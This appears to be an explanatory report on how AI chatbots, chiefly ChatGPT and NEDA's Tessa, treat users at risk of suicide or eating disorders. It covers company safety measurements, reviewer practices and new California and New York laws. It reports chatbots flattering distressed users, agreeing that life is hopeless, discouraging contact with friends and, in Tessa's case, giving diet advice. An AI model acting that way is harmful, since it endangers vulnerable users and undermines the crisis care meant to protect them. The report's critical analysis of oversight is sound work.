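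OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

OpenAI has since published several measurements. In October 2025, it reported that its new model followed the company's rules in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI also reported over 95 percent reliability in long conversations, but the chart beside that figure covers users who ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. A model that refuses to give instructions can still flatter the user or discourage them from calling a friend.

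The way OpenAI grades replies has a similar limitation. In a technical addendum from the same month, OpenAI explains that AI graders mainly check that a reply contains nothing its policies forbid. A harmless but useless reply can pass this check.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 percent in tests where the warning signs were spread across several conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these percentages are hard to interpret. A 50 percent improvement could mean going from 40 safe responses in 100 to 60, or from 60 to 90.

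Part of the improvement comes from "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The idea is reasonable, since a 988 center can also keep a record of an earlier contact. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes, which users can't correct if they can't see the notes.

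Long conversations have probably become safer, but outsiders have few ways to check this. VERA-MH stops at 30 turns, and most DistressBench conversations have three user messages or fewer. By comparison, Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for more than 300 hours. OpenAI has announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and it would help if other researchers could run them.

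### Who reads the conversations afterwards?

Detectors run while people use the product, so they can catch failures that the tests didn't predict. But they also sometimes underestimate how serious content is, a dangerous error known in triage as under-triage. In August 2025, OpenAI said this was usually why harmful content got through.

OpenAI's human reviewers read conversations that may call for a report to the police or an alert to a Trusted Contact, and decide whether the user is dangerous or in danger. A 988 supervisor instead decides whether the counselor handled the conversation well. An OpenAI reviewer could correctly alert a user's sister without recording that ChatGPT had spent the previous hour agreeing that life was hopeless.

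For its October 2025 update, OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 chatbot replies involving serious mental health situations. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. This resembles dispatch quality assurance, but OpenAI describes it as a comparison of models rather than a routine check of the replies users later receive.

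Each company also decides for itself what counts as a good reply. More than 50 people, including staff from AI labs, clinicians and people who had been suicidal, discussed this at a Partnership on AI workshop at OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026. Saltz and Leibowicz report broad agreement that companies can't just measure their own systems against their own criteria. Participants wanted common benchmarks and a trusted third party that could store sensitive conversations and let researchers study them.

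The workshop's primer gives these groups a shared starting point but sets no binding rules. Dispatchers also had no common standard until eleven years after Clawson began work on his protocol.

### How a chatbot left its script

In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had problems with its chatbot, Tessa, after the system changed and nobody checked it. Tessa taught people about body image and ways of coping. The researchers who designed it had written all of its replies in advance. In a randomized trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, it reduced their concerns about weight and shape.

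In the spring of 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its human helpline but keep offering its chatbot, Tessa. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and reported that it had advised her to count calories and lose weight. That advice can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

NPR reported at the time that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature the year before. Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity and that it would not have agreed.

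Whoever was right about the contract, NEDA had not decided that its chatbot should give diet advice. The trial was no longer good evidence of Tessa's safety, because it had tested a program that could give only prewritten replies. In a dispatch center, a medical director would have to approve such a change to the protocol. A reviewer who read a sample of conversations after the upgrade might also have found the problem before a member of the public did.

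General-purpose chatbots change much more often than Tessa did. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 reached users because OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Developers should therefore repeat safety tests whenever they change the model, its instructions or the product around it.

### What California and New York require

California and New York were the first states to require companies to have a plan for suicidal users of companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship over time. California's law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), defines these chatbots by what they can do rather than how companies advertise them. Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

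The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) contains the state's requirement for a crisis plan. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) covers the rule on telling users they are not talking to a human, and Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* summarizes the penalties.

| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
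| Crisis protocol | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and refer users to a service such as 988 |
| Saying that it is an AI | When a reasonable person could be misled; known minors are always told, with reminders every three hours | All users, at the start (at most once a day) and at least every three hours |
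| Reporting | Every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | No annual report |
| Who can go to court | A person injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| What it can cost | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

Under SB 243, companies will have to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their protocols. The number of referrals won't show whether a protocol works. It will rise if a detector mistakenly flags more song lyrics and fall if it misses more people in danger. The number of users who reached a counselor would be far more useful, but the law doesn't require companies to report it.

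A company can also show the required referral and then handle the rest of the conversation badly. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 states with such laws require a crisis protocol, but only Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when signs of a crisis are severe or keep recurring. Oregon's law, the most specific, requires the company to use clinical best practices to decide what the chatbot does next if a user still expresses suicidal thoughts after getting crisis resources. These three laws take effect in 2027.

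Neither the California law nor the New York law seems to have led to a prominent enforcement case yet. In November 2025, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said she wouldn't hesitate to hold companies accountable for unsafe AI products, WSHU (2025) reported. The California law took effect after the conversations that Zane Shamblin and Allan Brooks had with ChatGPT in 2025, so lawsuits like theirs have to rely on older law. According to OpenAI, a California court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding.

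Other states can sue without a companion-chatbot law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's case against Character.AI. The state alleges that the company misled parents and minors and failed to intervene meaningfully while its characters encouraged harmful behavior.

### Stricter rules for children

In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with a longer set known as Adam's Law, most of which applies from July 2027. Companies that let children use their chatbots will have to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified version. Such a rule might have stopped Tessa's upgrade, if Cass had recognized the change as substantial.

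If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line such as 988. Companies must also turn off their chatbots' lasting memory of conversations by default. This makes it harder for a child to form a long relationship with a chatbot, but it could also leave the chatbot with no record that the child mentioned suicide the day before. Regulators may have to decide whether OpenAI's safety summaries count as lasting memory.

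Adam's Law also comes closer to the reviews that dispatch centers and crisis lines use. According to the California State Senate, it includes independent audits, whose findings go to the attorney general, and a system for reporting incidents. The usefulness of that system will depend on which incidents count and whether anyone has to investigate them.

### What has no counterpart yet

A dispatcher can lose a certificate, a nurse or the medical director who approves a dispatch protocol can lose a license, and Vibrant can have a counselor taken off the line. Nobody at an AI company is known to hold a license that depends on how its chatbot treats suicidal users. A company can correct or withdraw a model for everyone at once, faster than any dispatch center can retrain its staff, but a new mistake can spread just as quickly. The company could make somebody answerable by naming a clinical director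 who must approve how the chatbot responds in emergencies and who has the power to stop a release.

AI companies also have no known equivalent of 988's rule that a supervisor must review every request for emergency responders. Humans couldn't review every conversation in which a user may be in danger. If 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, reading one conversation from each for five minutes would take 100,000 hours a week. But AI can do much of the reading. VERA-MH's judging step also works on real conversations, so a company could score far more of them than a dispatch center can, provided it protected users' privacy. Clinicians could then read the worst conversations and a random sample of those that no detector had flagged.

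The most serious cases are the hardest to find this way, because a company usually doesn't learn that a user has died. Sweden's register links cardiac arrests to emergency calls, but nothing similar links suicides to chatbot conversations. Outsiders have done the closest thing to a review. CNN's reporters read Zane Shamblin's messages, Sophie Rottenberg's family found hers, and Steven Adler studied Allan Brooks's transcript with his permission. An AI company could start with cases like these by inviting families to report a death and, if they agree, having independent clinicians read the whole conversation and publish what went wrong.
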